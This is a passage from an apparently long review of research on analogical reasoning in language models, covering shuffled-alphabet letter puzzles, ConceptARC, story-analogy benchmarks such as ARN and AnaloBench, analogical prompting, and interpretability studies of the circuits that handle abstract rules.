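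To test this, they used Hodel and West's alphabet and a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In an example from a preprint that Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted under the same title, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the source letters in the alphabet. Counting from zero, it found "q a h v" at positions 12 to 15 and m, which replaces v, at 17. It concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, wrote more code to apply this to f, and gave the correct answer, "k w b t". The researchers had not told it to use code or mentioned that positions might matter.

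When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as the 196 people who tried the same kinds of puzzle, but the version without code got only 21.7% right. When Webb and colleagues told the version with code not to run any, it scored only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the two systems. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped a little, but it still did much worse than people. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly said how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

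GPT-4 is unlikely to have solved the puzzles by recalling memorised answers. Hodel and West's puzzles were online before the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, but the preprint reports almost the same results with a second, newly invented alphabet. An older version, whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared, did about as badly without code as the newer one. Webb and colleagues also note that correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation of the rule, and that 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed another valid rule, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell found for people.

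The evidence has gaps. In the preprint, the results with code come from only 120 puzzles, because the researchers had to read each answer to score it. GPT-4 also got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence with a letter two places on. In these cases it had not used code to measure the gap in the source and answered as if the gap were one. Webb and colleagues treat this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. The errors could equally mean that GPT-4 used the most common pattern without examining the example, as the critics suspected.

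The reply also weakens one of the critics' points about people, because human robustness seems to depend partly on who takes the test. Webb and colleagues' participants found the wider spacing clearly harder, whereas Hodel and West's students had coped with it.

### Do the puzzles require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise of the reply. To solve the puzzle about "p d i c", they argue, a person does not need to know that c is the 24th letter of the new alphabet. It is enough to see that n comes after t, and then to find what comes after c. The puzzle needs only the ideas of "next" and "previous". Code turns it into a different puzzle:

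$$6\;7\;8\;9 \rightarrow 6\;7\;8\;10, \qquad 21\;22\;23\;24 \rightarrow \;?$$

This is a very common kind of number sequence. Lewis and Mitchell add that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who introduced letter-string puzzles, meant them to involve no arithmetic. They note that code helped less with sorting and correcting a sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

Webb and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by redescribing them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found the redescription without help. The point has some force, because GPT-4 with code managed re-representation, which means describing a situation differently so that it can be matched with another. Petersen and colleagues interpret the failures with new alphabets as trouble with this, as well as with retrieval and abstraction. But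 GPT-4 succeeded by converting unfamiliar material into familiar material, so the result does not show that it could apply the relation to the unfamiliar material directly.

Measurements from both sides help to locate the failure. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could nearly always name the letter after a given one, but Webb and colleagues found that it could rarely say how two given letters were related. The puzzle requires both abilities, because the solver has to recognise how t is related to n before applying the same relation to c. GPT-4 was good at applying a named relation but bad at identifying one itself, at least when it had to express the relation as a number. Identifying the relation in the source is a large part of analogical reasoning, so it is hard to treat the counting problem as a separate handicap that hid a sound ability to reason.

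The critics have shown that GPT-3 and GPT-4 reasoned by analogy unreliably, and that high scores on familiar material were a poor guide to scores on unfamiliar material, but not that the models only recited what they had memorized. The models solved some puzzles in alphabets that Lewis and Mitchell had just invented, and lucky guesses would have been rare because they had to write out each answer. Webb and colleagues have shown that GPT-4, with a tool for the counting it did badly, could devise and explain a method that suited a new alphabet. However, they did not test the tool on symbol alphabets, and difficulty with counting does not explain the results for moved blanks or story order, since neither task requires counting through an alphabet.

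### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on the shuffled-alphabet benchmark from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 puzzles at each spacing.

| Share correct | One letter apart | Two letters apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
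| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4 made five mistakes in 600 puzzles at the narrower spacing and 16 at the wider one. GPT-4 had failed nearly four out of five puzzles of the same kind. People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% at the wider spacing; four of the five models scored higher, and GLM-5.3 scored well below that. The comparison with people is rough because Long and colleagues did not test people themselves.

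These results show that some language models can solve problems with shuffled alphabets, so the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are not evidence of a permanent limit on language models in general. Models also do not seem to need code to solve these problems, since Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up. However, GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the spacing widened, much as the critics would expect of a model that relied on the most common pattern.

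Working through the puzzle before answering probably accounts for part of the improvement. At the narrower spacing, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% on its low reasoning setting and 99.17% on its high one. Lewis and Mitchell had deliberately used short prompts that asked for an immediate answer, and left models trained to reason at length for later work. Someone interested in what a model can do without extended reasoning could therefore argue that the 2026 results address a different question. The newer test is more relevant to a researcher who wants useful hypotheses and can wait a few seconds for them.

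The models still had difficulty with one of the six rules, which was to repair a broken sequence. At the wider spacing, Kimi-K3 corrected only 48% of the sequences, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to spot and repair a break in an unfamiliar order, but they say the cause can't be determined from accuracy alone. The scoring may partly explain the low results, because some of the newer models' mistakes could be defensible answers that follow a different rule. In the preprint of Webb and colleagues' reply, GPT-4 with code missed all ten puzzles of this kind at the wider spacing, but every one of its answers followed another valid rule. For instance, if "b f g h i" becomes "e f g h i", a solver might decide that the first letter always changes to e.

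The benchmark is also limited because it uses a single alphabet and tests six rules separately. Hodel and West published the alphabet in 2023, and both their puzzles and those of Webb and colleagues are online. Newer models may have been trained on this material, which would make it more familiar to them than it was to GPT-3. The varied scores suggest that exposure did not guarantee success, but a new alphabet would have been a cleaner test. The benchmark also applies only one rule at a time, to a target that closely resembles the source. It omits the complications that both people and models handled badly in Lewis and Mitchell's study, such as a reversed target or letters in pairs.

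It contains no symbols either. No published study from 2026 appears to have repeated the symbol-alphabet tests, so the most recent results are those of Stevenson and colleagues, who tested models from 2024. GPT-5.4 might well solve such puzzles easily, but symbols produced the largest drops in performance in the older studies.

### Right answers from unintended rules

As models' scores have risen, critics have increasingly argued that a correct answer does not show which rule produced it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Mitchell, examined this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle centres on a simple idea, such as inside and outside.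 Beger and colleagues asked three models to state their rule as well as give an answer, and compared them with people who had done the same for an earlier study.

OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it could run code, slightly more than the 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colours, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. As with the CoinRun agent, a rule like this can fit all the examples and still fail on the next case.

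The comparison with people is not quite fair. People saw coloured pictures, while the models read grids of numbers that stood for colours, and people might also have used the numbers if they had seen them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 worked from pictures, it got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them, so it sometimes found the rule but failed to apply it.

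Another way to test whether a solver has found the intended rule is to have it apply the rule many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with three worked examples and ten grids to complete. They tested only models that anyone can download, so their results do not cover the strongest commercial ones. The best model solved 63.48% of the individual grids, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

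Two simple calculations help to interpret these figures. If a model either found the rule and applied it perfectly or missed it completely, it would get all ten grids right in about 63% of the puzzles. If each grid were an independent chance of success, the figure would be about

$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.01$$

or 1%. The actual result lies between the two. The models often seem to have found something that held across several grids but not across all ten. This could be a rule that covered only some cases, or a correct rule that they applied carelessly. A single wrong cell made an answer count as wrong, so careless slips may explain a good part of it.

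The models did worst on puzzles about counting (best score 33%), putting things in order (40%), and telling whether things are the same or different (44%). The best score on puzzles about the centre of a grid was 83%. The low score for counting fits Webb and colleagues' view that counting is a particular weakness of language models. The low score for "same or different" is harder to explain this way, because sameness is one of the most basic relations an analogy can use.

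## Recognising and recalling analogies between distant situations

In most of these puzzles the source and the target consist of the same kind of material, so a solver rarely has to choose between a case that looks like the target and one that works like it, as someone looking for a hypothesis often must. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) gives a business example. A drone maker is considering keeping ownership of its drones, maintaining them itself and charging customers by the flight hour. Managers may think first of printers and ink, which also combine a durable product with repeated payments. But printer companies profit from the ink, whereas the drone maker would earn money from flying time and treat spare parts as a cost. A better source is Rolls-Royce, which kept ownership of its jet engines, charged for the hours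 they ran and bore the risk of breakdowns.

The two views of language models lead to different predictions about such cases. A model that reasons by relations should prefer the jet engines, while one that relies on familiar patterns should prefer the printer. Near analogies do little to settle the dispute, because on either view a model should easily pick a source that resembles the target in both ways. It also matters whether the model has to recognise a good source or recall one. Most tests supply both the source and the target, so the model doesn't have to recall anything.

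### When appearance and relations disagree

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 1,096 items built from short stories that illustrate proverbs. Each item has a first story and two others to choose from, one that illustrates the same proverb as the first (the right answer) and one that illustrates a different proverb.

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of the harder items. In it, Johnny has too many projects and short deadlines, but he works as hard as he can, and his boss notices and offers him a raise. The wrong answer is also about a problem at work, but it ends in rejection. The right answer is about a couple whose second anniversary is tomorrow, after hardships including a break-up.

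Both the correct answer and the wrong one can be near to the first story or far from it. Sourati and colleagues compared the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each pair of stories, and called a wrong answer near if it matched the first story on at least three. For far analogies, they used a program that measures similarity in meaning to find the story least like the first among those with the same proverb. GPT-3.5 drafted the near analogies, and the researchers edited them.

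| Right answer | Wrong answer | People | GPT-4 | Similarity program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Far | 98.6% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| Near | Near | 97.2% | 92.5% | 71.5% |
| Far | Far | 96.8% | 57.1% | 12.6% |
| Far | Near | 91.4% | 29.1% | 1.0% |

On the hardest items, GPT-4 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was choosing the wrong story because it looked right, not just failing to see the analogy. When Sourati and colleagues asked for the most similar story instead of the best analogy, the results were much the same, which suggests that the models did not distinguish between the two questions.

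The test is extreme because real analogies will seldom look so unlike their targets. The researchers used the similarity program to choose the far analogies, which partly explains the program's low scores on them. The human scores come from only two research assistants, who answered 120 items. GPT-4 had done much better on the 18 far story analogies from the 2023 study, but in that study neither option looked like the source, and the correct one could match it almost sentence by sentence.

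Giving the models solved examples had limited benefit. GPT-4 improved slightly on far analogies. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained close to ten points on them but lost much of their accuracy on near ones. The examples may have taught these models to reject the similar-looking story without making them better at comparing relations. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 74.6% on the hardest items but only 60.7% on the easiest, so its success is weak evidence of skill at analogy.

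### Longer stories

A model may also lose track of the relations in a long description. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AnaloBench* with 340 sentences that they wrote or collected and sorted into groups of analogous ones. For example, "You can't pour from an empty cup" belongs with "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". They avoided repeating topics or wording within a group so that a model could not use the repetition as a shortcut. They then used GPT-4 to expand each sentence into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences. One story based on the empty cup sentence is about a woman called Maria who looks after everyone else until she collapses from exhaustion.

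Given four options, GPT-4 picked the right single sentence 89.1% of the time, compared with 96.0% for people. With 30-sentence stories, GPT-4 scored 60.7% and people 73.3%. Most other models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones on the long stories. The human figure for long stories is rough because it comes from three people who judged just 30 items and discussed their disagreements. They said the 30-sentence stories were easier than the 10-sentence ones because the extra detail cleared up ambiguities.

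The wrong options in AnaloBench came from other groups and were not chosen to look like the target, so something besides tempting distractors must have caused the drop. In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies* (2025), thirteen models ranked several stories by how analogous they were to a source story. The best scores were 70% on one set (GPT-4) and 46.4% on the other (GPT-4o). Here the models did give too much weight to similar characters and settings, and they overlooked the higher-order relations that connect events.

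All these scores are from models released in 2024 or earlier. There appear to be no published results on ARN or AnaloBench for the large reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) say they know of no systematic assessment of systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Newer models probably do better, because GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4 on shuffled alphabets, but that is an inference from a very different task.

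The most recent evidence, from the benchmark *ARCANA* (October 2026), suggests that models are still weak at distant analogies. Solvers must apply ideas from the real world, such as physical phenomena, to puzzles made of abstract symbols. People solved the puzzles reliably, and models did substantially worse. Prompting the models to revise their concepts and reflect on their answers narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, the format follows ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that are already hard for models, so some failures may have little to do with the distance between source and target.

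### Matching the parts of scientific systems

A scientific hypothesis usually depends on which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other, but a solver can choose the right story without stating these correspondences. *Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether solvers can identify them, using SCAR, a set of 400 analogies between systems from 13 fields. In one analogy, the solver receives a list of the parts of a camera and a list of the parts of an eye, and has to pair them up: film with retina, diaphragm with iris, aperture with pupil, lens with lens, and the black paint inside the camera with the choroid, a dark layer in the eye.

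GPT-4 paired 73.3% of the parts correctly but got every pair right in only 58.5% of the analogies. Two graduate students averaged 85.9% and 83.4%. Background text on both systems and one worked example raised GPT-4's scores to 77.2% and 64.0%, so missing knowledge explains only some of the gap between GPT-4 and the students. GPT-4 did well on analogies between biology and chemistry but poorly on some within literature, so difficulty did not simply increase with the distance between fields.

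Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could complete an analogy without identifying the relation behind it. They asked it to solve word analogies such as "riverbank is to bridge as floor is to stairs", where a bridge links riverbanks and stairs link floors, and separately to pick the relation each analogy used. GPT-4 got both questions right on only about 60% of the items where it got at least one right.

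In a harder version of SCAR, the models read descriptions of the two systems and had to decide which parts to compare. They found relatively few of the annotators' pairs but proposed some reasonable ones that the annotators had not listed. This task is closer to what a researcher would want from a model, though somebody had still chosen the two systems. SCAR draws on analogies found online, so comparisons like the camera and the eye may have appeared many times in the models' training data. Recent reasoning models seem to have no published scores on SCAR or ARN.

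### Supplying a source

Overlooking a useful analogy, as the students did with the fortress story, is common. Petersen and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus from 1993, in which surface similarity affected which cases people could retrieve. One explanation is how people store what they learn. Someone who remembers the solar system as objects circling a central force is more likely to think of it when studying atoms than someone who remembers it as bodies held together by gravity.

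A language model's memory is mostly what it retained from its training data, so when it fails to mention a good source, researchers cannot easily tell whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to retrieve it. Ye and colleagues therefore did not test recall from memory in AnaloBench and put the possible sources in the prompt instead. In their second task, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude had to find the ten best matches for a story in a list of 200. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than chance when each story was a single sentence, but with longer stories both models did little better than chance. The task has no human score for comparison because the reading would have taken too long. The longest list ran to about 110,000 tokens, which would have strained models of that time on any task.

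Puranam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a much shorter list of two stories. The first was the tumour problem with its solution. In the second, dolphins push drowning sailors in every direction, but the rescued sailors believe that dolphins push people towards land, because only those pushed that way survive to report it. GPT-4 then received one of two business problems. In one, a factory needs supplies that neither the roads nor the railways can carry alone, so it could divide them between the two, as the doctor divides the radiation between beams. In the other, a voluntary training course seems to raise productivity but fails once it is compulsory, because the good results came only from employees who chose to finish it, much as the reports about dolphins came only from sailors who survived.

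Without a hint, GPT-4 did not report using either story in any of its 30 runs. It still solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs, perhaps because it already knew about this kind of bias, but it solved the factory problem in only one of 15. After a hint that one of the stories could help, it solved both problems every time. Its predecessor, GPT-3, behaved similarly with the fortress story, but in far fewer runs. Students also did better with a hint, but only 37% then solved the training problem and 9% the factory problem.

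The hint did not make GPT-4 selective. It reported using the right story in all 30 runs and the wrong one in 29. Of the 92 students who had the hint, 30 reported using the right story and 12 the wrong one. Most of GPT-4's bad analogies rested on surface similarity. For the factory on the coast, for example, it drew on the dolphins and suggested carrying goods with underwater drones.

Puranam and colleagues conclude that models could generate analogies while people judge them. Their results are stronger evidence for having people judge analogies than for having models generate them. After the hint, GPT-4 always named the right story, but a system that named both stories every time would do the same. GPT-4 had also just read the stories, so the experiment does not show that it could have found a useful source among everything it had learned.

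### Asking a model to write its own example

With analogical prompting, a model has to come up with the source problem itself. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) told models to recall problems related to a given problem and write out their solutions before answering the original question. On tasks that included mathematics and programming, this method beat both telling the model to reason step by step and giving it worked examples written by people.

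These gains may have come from recalling useful problems and transferring their solutions, or from writing worked examples of any kind. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested the second possibility by instructing GPT-3.5 to write irrelevant examples. Before a question about adding numbers in base 7, for instance, it might explain how to bake chocolate chip cookies or how photosynthesis works.

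On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got 71.5% right after writing relevant examples and 75.3% after writing irrelevant ones about biology. On the harder MATH set, relevant examples again gave the lowest score, 33.3%, while the irrelevant kinds gave between 34.1% and 36.3%. But on five tasks involving logic, time and sorting words, relevant examples gave the best average, 63.2%, with biology examples close behind at 61.7%.

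Qin and colleagues traced the odd result in mathematics to errors in the examples. Problems that resembled a hard question tended to be hard themselves, and GPT-3.5 solved only 62% of its relevant examples correctly, compared with 86% of its random mathematics problems. The researchers then had GPT-4 supply the answers to the examples. On MATH, relevant examples gave the best score, 44.4%, compared with 40.0% for random mathematics problems, while on GSM8K the kinds of example performed about equally well. Relevance therefore helped on the harder problems when the worked solutions were right. A model that recalls a suitable source but gets it wrong may do worse than one that recalls nothing.

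This is still weak evidence about distant analogies, because the relevant examples were usually near ones, such as another problem about number bases. Qin and colleagues also checked relevance with a program that measures similarity in meaning, so a distant source with the right relations would have counted as irrelevant. A similar program scored 1% on ARN's hardest items.

### Abstracting before mapping

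If surface details mislead a model, removing them before the comparison might help. Khojasteh and colleagues tried this with a method called YARN. A language model splits each story into events, then describes each event in more general terms. "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload", with the label "struggle". In the story about the couple, the break-up becomes "relationship loss", which is also labelled "struggle".

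A separate program then does the mapping. It turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. For two events $a_1$ and $a_2$ in one story and two events $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the other, the basic score is

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(a_1, b_1) + \cos(a_2, b_2)\right]$$

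When the program also uses labels such as "struggle", it includes their similarity in the average. It accepts the highest-scoring matches first, rejecting any that would pair one event with two others. It then adds up the scores of the accepted matches and chooses the story with the highest total.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested the method with two small models on ARN and on a set of shorter stories with four options. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B:

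| Share correct | Short stories | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping without abstraction | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| Mapping after abstraction | 46% | 63% | 47% |
| Model answers directly | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Model reasons step by step | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Abstraction nearly doubled the program's accuracy on far analogies, and the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar gain. Accuracy on near analogies fell slightly, presumably because surface details had helped identify the right answer there. Even with abstraction, the program did no better than chance on far analogies. Abstraction stopped surface details from misleading the program but didn't enable it to find the shared relations reliably. This may be partly because the program still compares descriptions by similarity of meaning, and a small model may choose descriptions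 that are too general or too specific.

Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-8B much better at near analogies but worse at far ones. Models trained to reason at length may therefore still struggle with far analogies, although the strongest of them are much more capable than Qwen3-8B.

Khojasteh and colleagues supplied all the stories, so they did not test whether abstraction helps a model recall a source. Research on people suggests that it might. An investigator could describe a puzzling AI system as a learner that pursues something that always accompanied success, without mentioning games, rewards or networks, and then ask a model where else this happens. There seems to be no published test of whether such a description retrieves better sources than the usual technical one.

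## What happens inside a model when it solves an analogy

Two models can get the same score on a set of analogies but reach their answers in different ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed this in small networks they trained from scratch. Each problem followed either an ABA pattern, such as "cat dog cat", or an ABB pattern, such as "cat dog dog". The network saw one complete example, then the first two items of another, and had to supply the third.

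Some networks were trained on data in which any item could appear as either A or B. Others were trained on data in which half of the items appeared only as A and half only as B, so they could succeed by memorising each item's role. Both kinds of network scored close to the maximum on new problems like those in their training data. Li and Webb then altered the internal activity that should represent the rule. Networks from the first group switched to the other rule's answer 98% of the time, while those from the second almost never did. When they reversed the roles of the items, networks that had learned fixed roles from a vocabulary of 100 items failed, but those with larger vocabularies did not.

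A counterfactual variant can expose the same kind of shortcut, but only if the tester guesses which familiar pattern the model relies on. Looking inside the model is a more direct way to find out.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Its internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Within each layer, components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

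Probing means training a simple classifier to read information from this activity, such as whether two stories are analogous. If the classifier succeeds on new cases, the information is present, although the model may not use it. Patching means replacing part of the activity in one run with activity recorded in another. If the answer changes as expected, that part of the activity affects the answer.

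*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives a simple example of patching. A model reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" and should answer "dirty". It then reads "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", where the examples no longer share a relation. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second makes "dirty" more probable there, that head helps carry the relation.

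If a model solves analogies using abstract relations, some of its internal activity should represent the same relation whatever the words are, and changing that activity should change the answer. If it relies on familiar patterns instead, the activity behind its answers should depend on particular words or layouts.

### Encoding a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for relations in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. They used word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only analogies for which the model could name both authors, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from a missing fact. They also left out any analogy that the model could solve without the first pair.

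Lee and colleagues first stopped the last word of the prompt from drawing on particular earlier words. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers considerably impaired the model's answers. To find out what the activity at these positions represented, they copied it into another prompt that led the model to describe it in words, such as "author of". Facts about the individual names appeared whether or not the model answered correctly, but the relation appeared much less often when the answer was wrong. This fits the view that correct answers depend on relations as well as knowledge about the things compared.

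Some errors had another cause. Lee and colleagues took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that it had got right, keeping the relation the same. This corrected between 32.3% and 38.4% of the errors, depending on the model. For the errors that remained, they patched activity from the second name into the word "as", which links the two halves. That corrected a further 25.9% to 38.1% of the remaining cases. For Gemma-7B, which improved most, the two steps together corrected

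$$0.384 + (1 - 0.384) \times 0.381 \approx 0.619$$

or about 62% of the errors. The patch added nothing from outside, because it moved activity that the model had already computed for the same prompt. In those cases the model had apparently encoded the relation but failed to apply it to the new item. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually find a relation easy to apply once they have identified it.

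The percentages are probably inflated, because the test covered only three relations (author, composer and official language) and the researchers reported the combination of layers that worked best. GPT-4 had the opposite difficulty with shuffled alphabets, where it could apply a named relation but seldom identify one. The harder step may therefore depend on the model or the task.

### Lining up two stories

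Lee and colleagues also examined how models match a source story with a target. Each of their 360 questions offered an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source. In layers 20 to 30 of a Qwen2.5 model, around the middle of the network, a probe distinguished the analogous pairs from the merely similar ones with an average accuracy of 82.9%.

To measure how well two stories lined up, they took each word in the source and found the word in the other story with the most similar activity. A pair counted only if each word was the other's best match:

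$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\text{number of words in the shorter story}}$$

In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", much as a person would match them. When the model chose correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. Lee and colleagues did not test whether changing the alignment would change the model's choice, so they cannot say that better alignment caused the right answers.

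A model might also represent an analogy without using it in its answer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing probes of small Llama 3 models with the models' answers. The task was to rank stories from ARN, the proverb benchmark, so that those with the same proverb as a given story came first. A perfect ranking scored 1.

The best probes scored about 0.35, and so did the small models when asked directly, so the simple probes found no ability beyond what the models' answers showed. The small models seem to have had very little ability to compare stories, since their answers ranked a matching story above a non-matching one only 45% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when asked, which is good evidence that newer and larger models are much better at this. But the ranking mixed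 near and far analogies, so the scores don't show whether these models have overcome the earlier models' trouble with far ones.

The study's title refers to another task, finding passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that repeat a rhetorical pattern. Probes scored 0.93 on this task, while a small Llama model scored only 0.18 when asked. But a rule that ranked passages only by how close together they were in the sermon scored 0.98, so the probes may have picked up little more than position. The gap between the probes' score and the model's is therefore poor evidence that the model understands the rhetoric but cannot express it.

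### A circuit for abstract rules

The most detailed account of how a model might handle relations comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples and an unfinished third, following the same ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used. They chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together, but it still answered correctly 95% of the time.

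Suppose the prompt contains "cat dog cat", "sun key sun" and "pen cup", so that the answer is "pen". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three steps:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "cat", they register that this item matches the first one, and represent it by its role, A, rather than as the word "cat".
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work with the roles. An A came third in both complete examples, so they predict another A.
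3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

To test the account, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat", which both end in "cat" but with the word playing the role of A in the first and B in the second. When they patched the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. They also switched heads off, starting with the most important, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off less important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

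This is stronger evidence for the relational view than any test score, because it identifies activity that represents a role and shows that the answer depends on that activity. But the first two kinds of head also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The rule is also very simple, since it involves only whether two items are the same.

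*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the circuit in three smaller models as the number of examples rose from none to ten. Gemma 2-2B got 17% of ABA problems right after one example and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Patching their activity from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. With no examples in the prompt, patching raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that the examples strengthen a circuit the model already has rather than creating a new one.

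Wessel also patched the induction heads between prompts that had the same rule but no words in common. In Llama 3.1-8B with one example, this worked as well as patching between prompts that shared words. In Gemma it produced about two-thirds as much improvement on ABA problems, and in Qwen 3-4B about half as much. Models therefore seem to differ in how abstractly they represent the rule.

Letter strings are a harder test because the solver has to know an order, not just notice a repetition. Wessel looked for the circuit in Gemma 2-2B on two rules, one that moves the last letter forward ("a b c" becomes "a b d") and one that moves the first letter back ("b c d" becomes "a c d"). The leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but different heads did the abstracting. Perhaps the later steps are general while the first depends on the kind of relation. Wessel calls this a check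 and "not a full replication", since it covered one model and did not include patching between prompts with different numbers of examples. It also used the ordinary alphabet, and nobody seems to have traced the circuit on a shuffled one, the case critics and defenders disagree about.

### How training could produce analogies

In Yang and colleagues' task, the prompt supplies everything the model needs. Other analogies depend on what a model learned in training. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) offer a mathematical theory of these in *Feature Resemblance*. They define an analogy as an argument that if two things share certain properties, they probably share another. For example, a model that learns that chairs and sofas are for resting, and that sofas are furniture, should conclude by analogy that chairs are furniture too.

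Xu and colleagues proved that training a very simplified transformer can give things with shared properties nearly the same internal representation, so whatever the model then learns about one automatically applies to the other. They also proved that the order of learning matters. The model can infer that chairs are furniture if it learns that chairs and sofas are alike before it learns that sofas are furniture, but in the reverse order it can memorise every fact it was taught and still not make that inference.

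They found a similar pattern when they gave extra training to three real models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models drew the intended conclusion in 72% to 86% of cases when they learned the facts together or learned the likeness first, but in only 33% to 53% when they learned the likeness last. Order therefore mattered less than in the theory, where a model trained in the wrong order could only guess.

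The theory does not settle whether models grasp relations. Xu and colleagues say that their definition is consistent with Gentner's, since the things compared can be pairs of objects. But their examples transfer ordinary properties, and things that share many properties are often similar on the surface. They also count a transfer as a success whether or not the conclusion is true. The theory is also limited to facts learned in training, while someone who wants hypotheses about an unfamiliar AI system would probably describe that system in the prompt.

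Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closer to Gentner's idea in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on two groups of items that shared no members but had the same relations among them. The networks then had to match items in the first group to their counterparts in the second. They learned to do this only after memorising the facts and learning to chain them together. By that time, the networks' representations of corresponding items had aligned, so that adding a fixed vector to one gave the other, as in the parallelogram theory of word analogies. In two Gemma 2 models, the representations of corresponding items also became more similar in the later layers, as the right answer became more probable. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational.

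### A third position

Models form representations of relations, and some of these affect their answers. But models may fail to apply a relation they have encoded, and they often represent it together with details of the wording. This evidence from inside models fits neither of the original views very well. A third position is that models have relational representations but use them unevenly.

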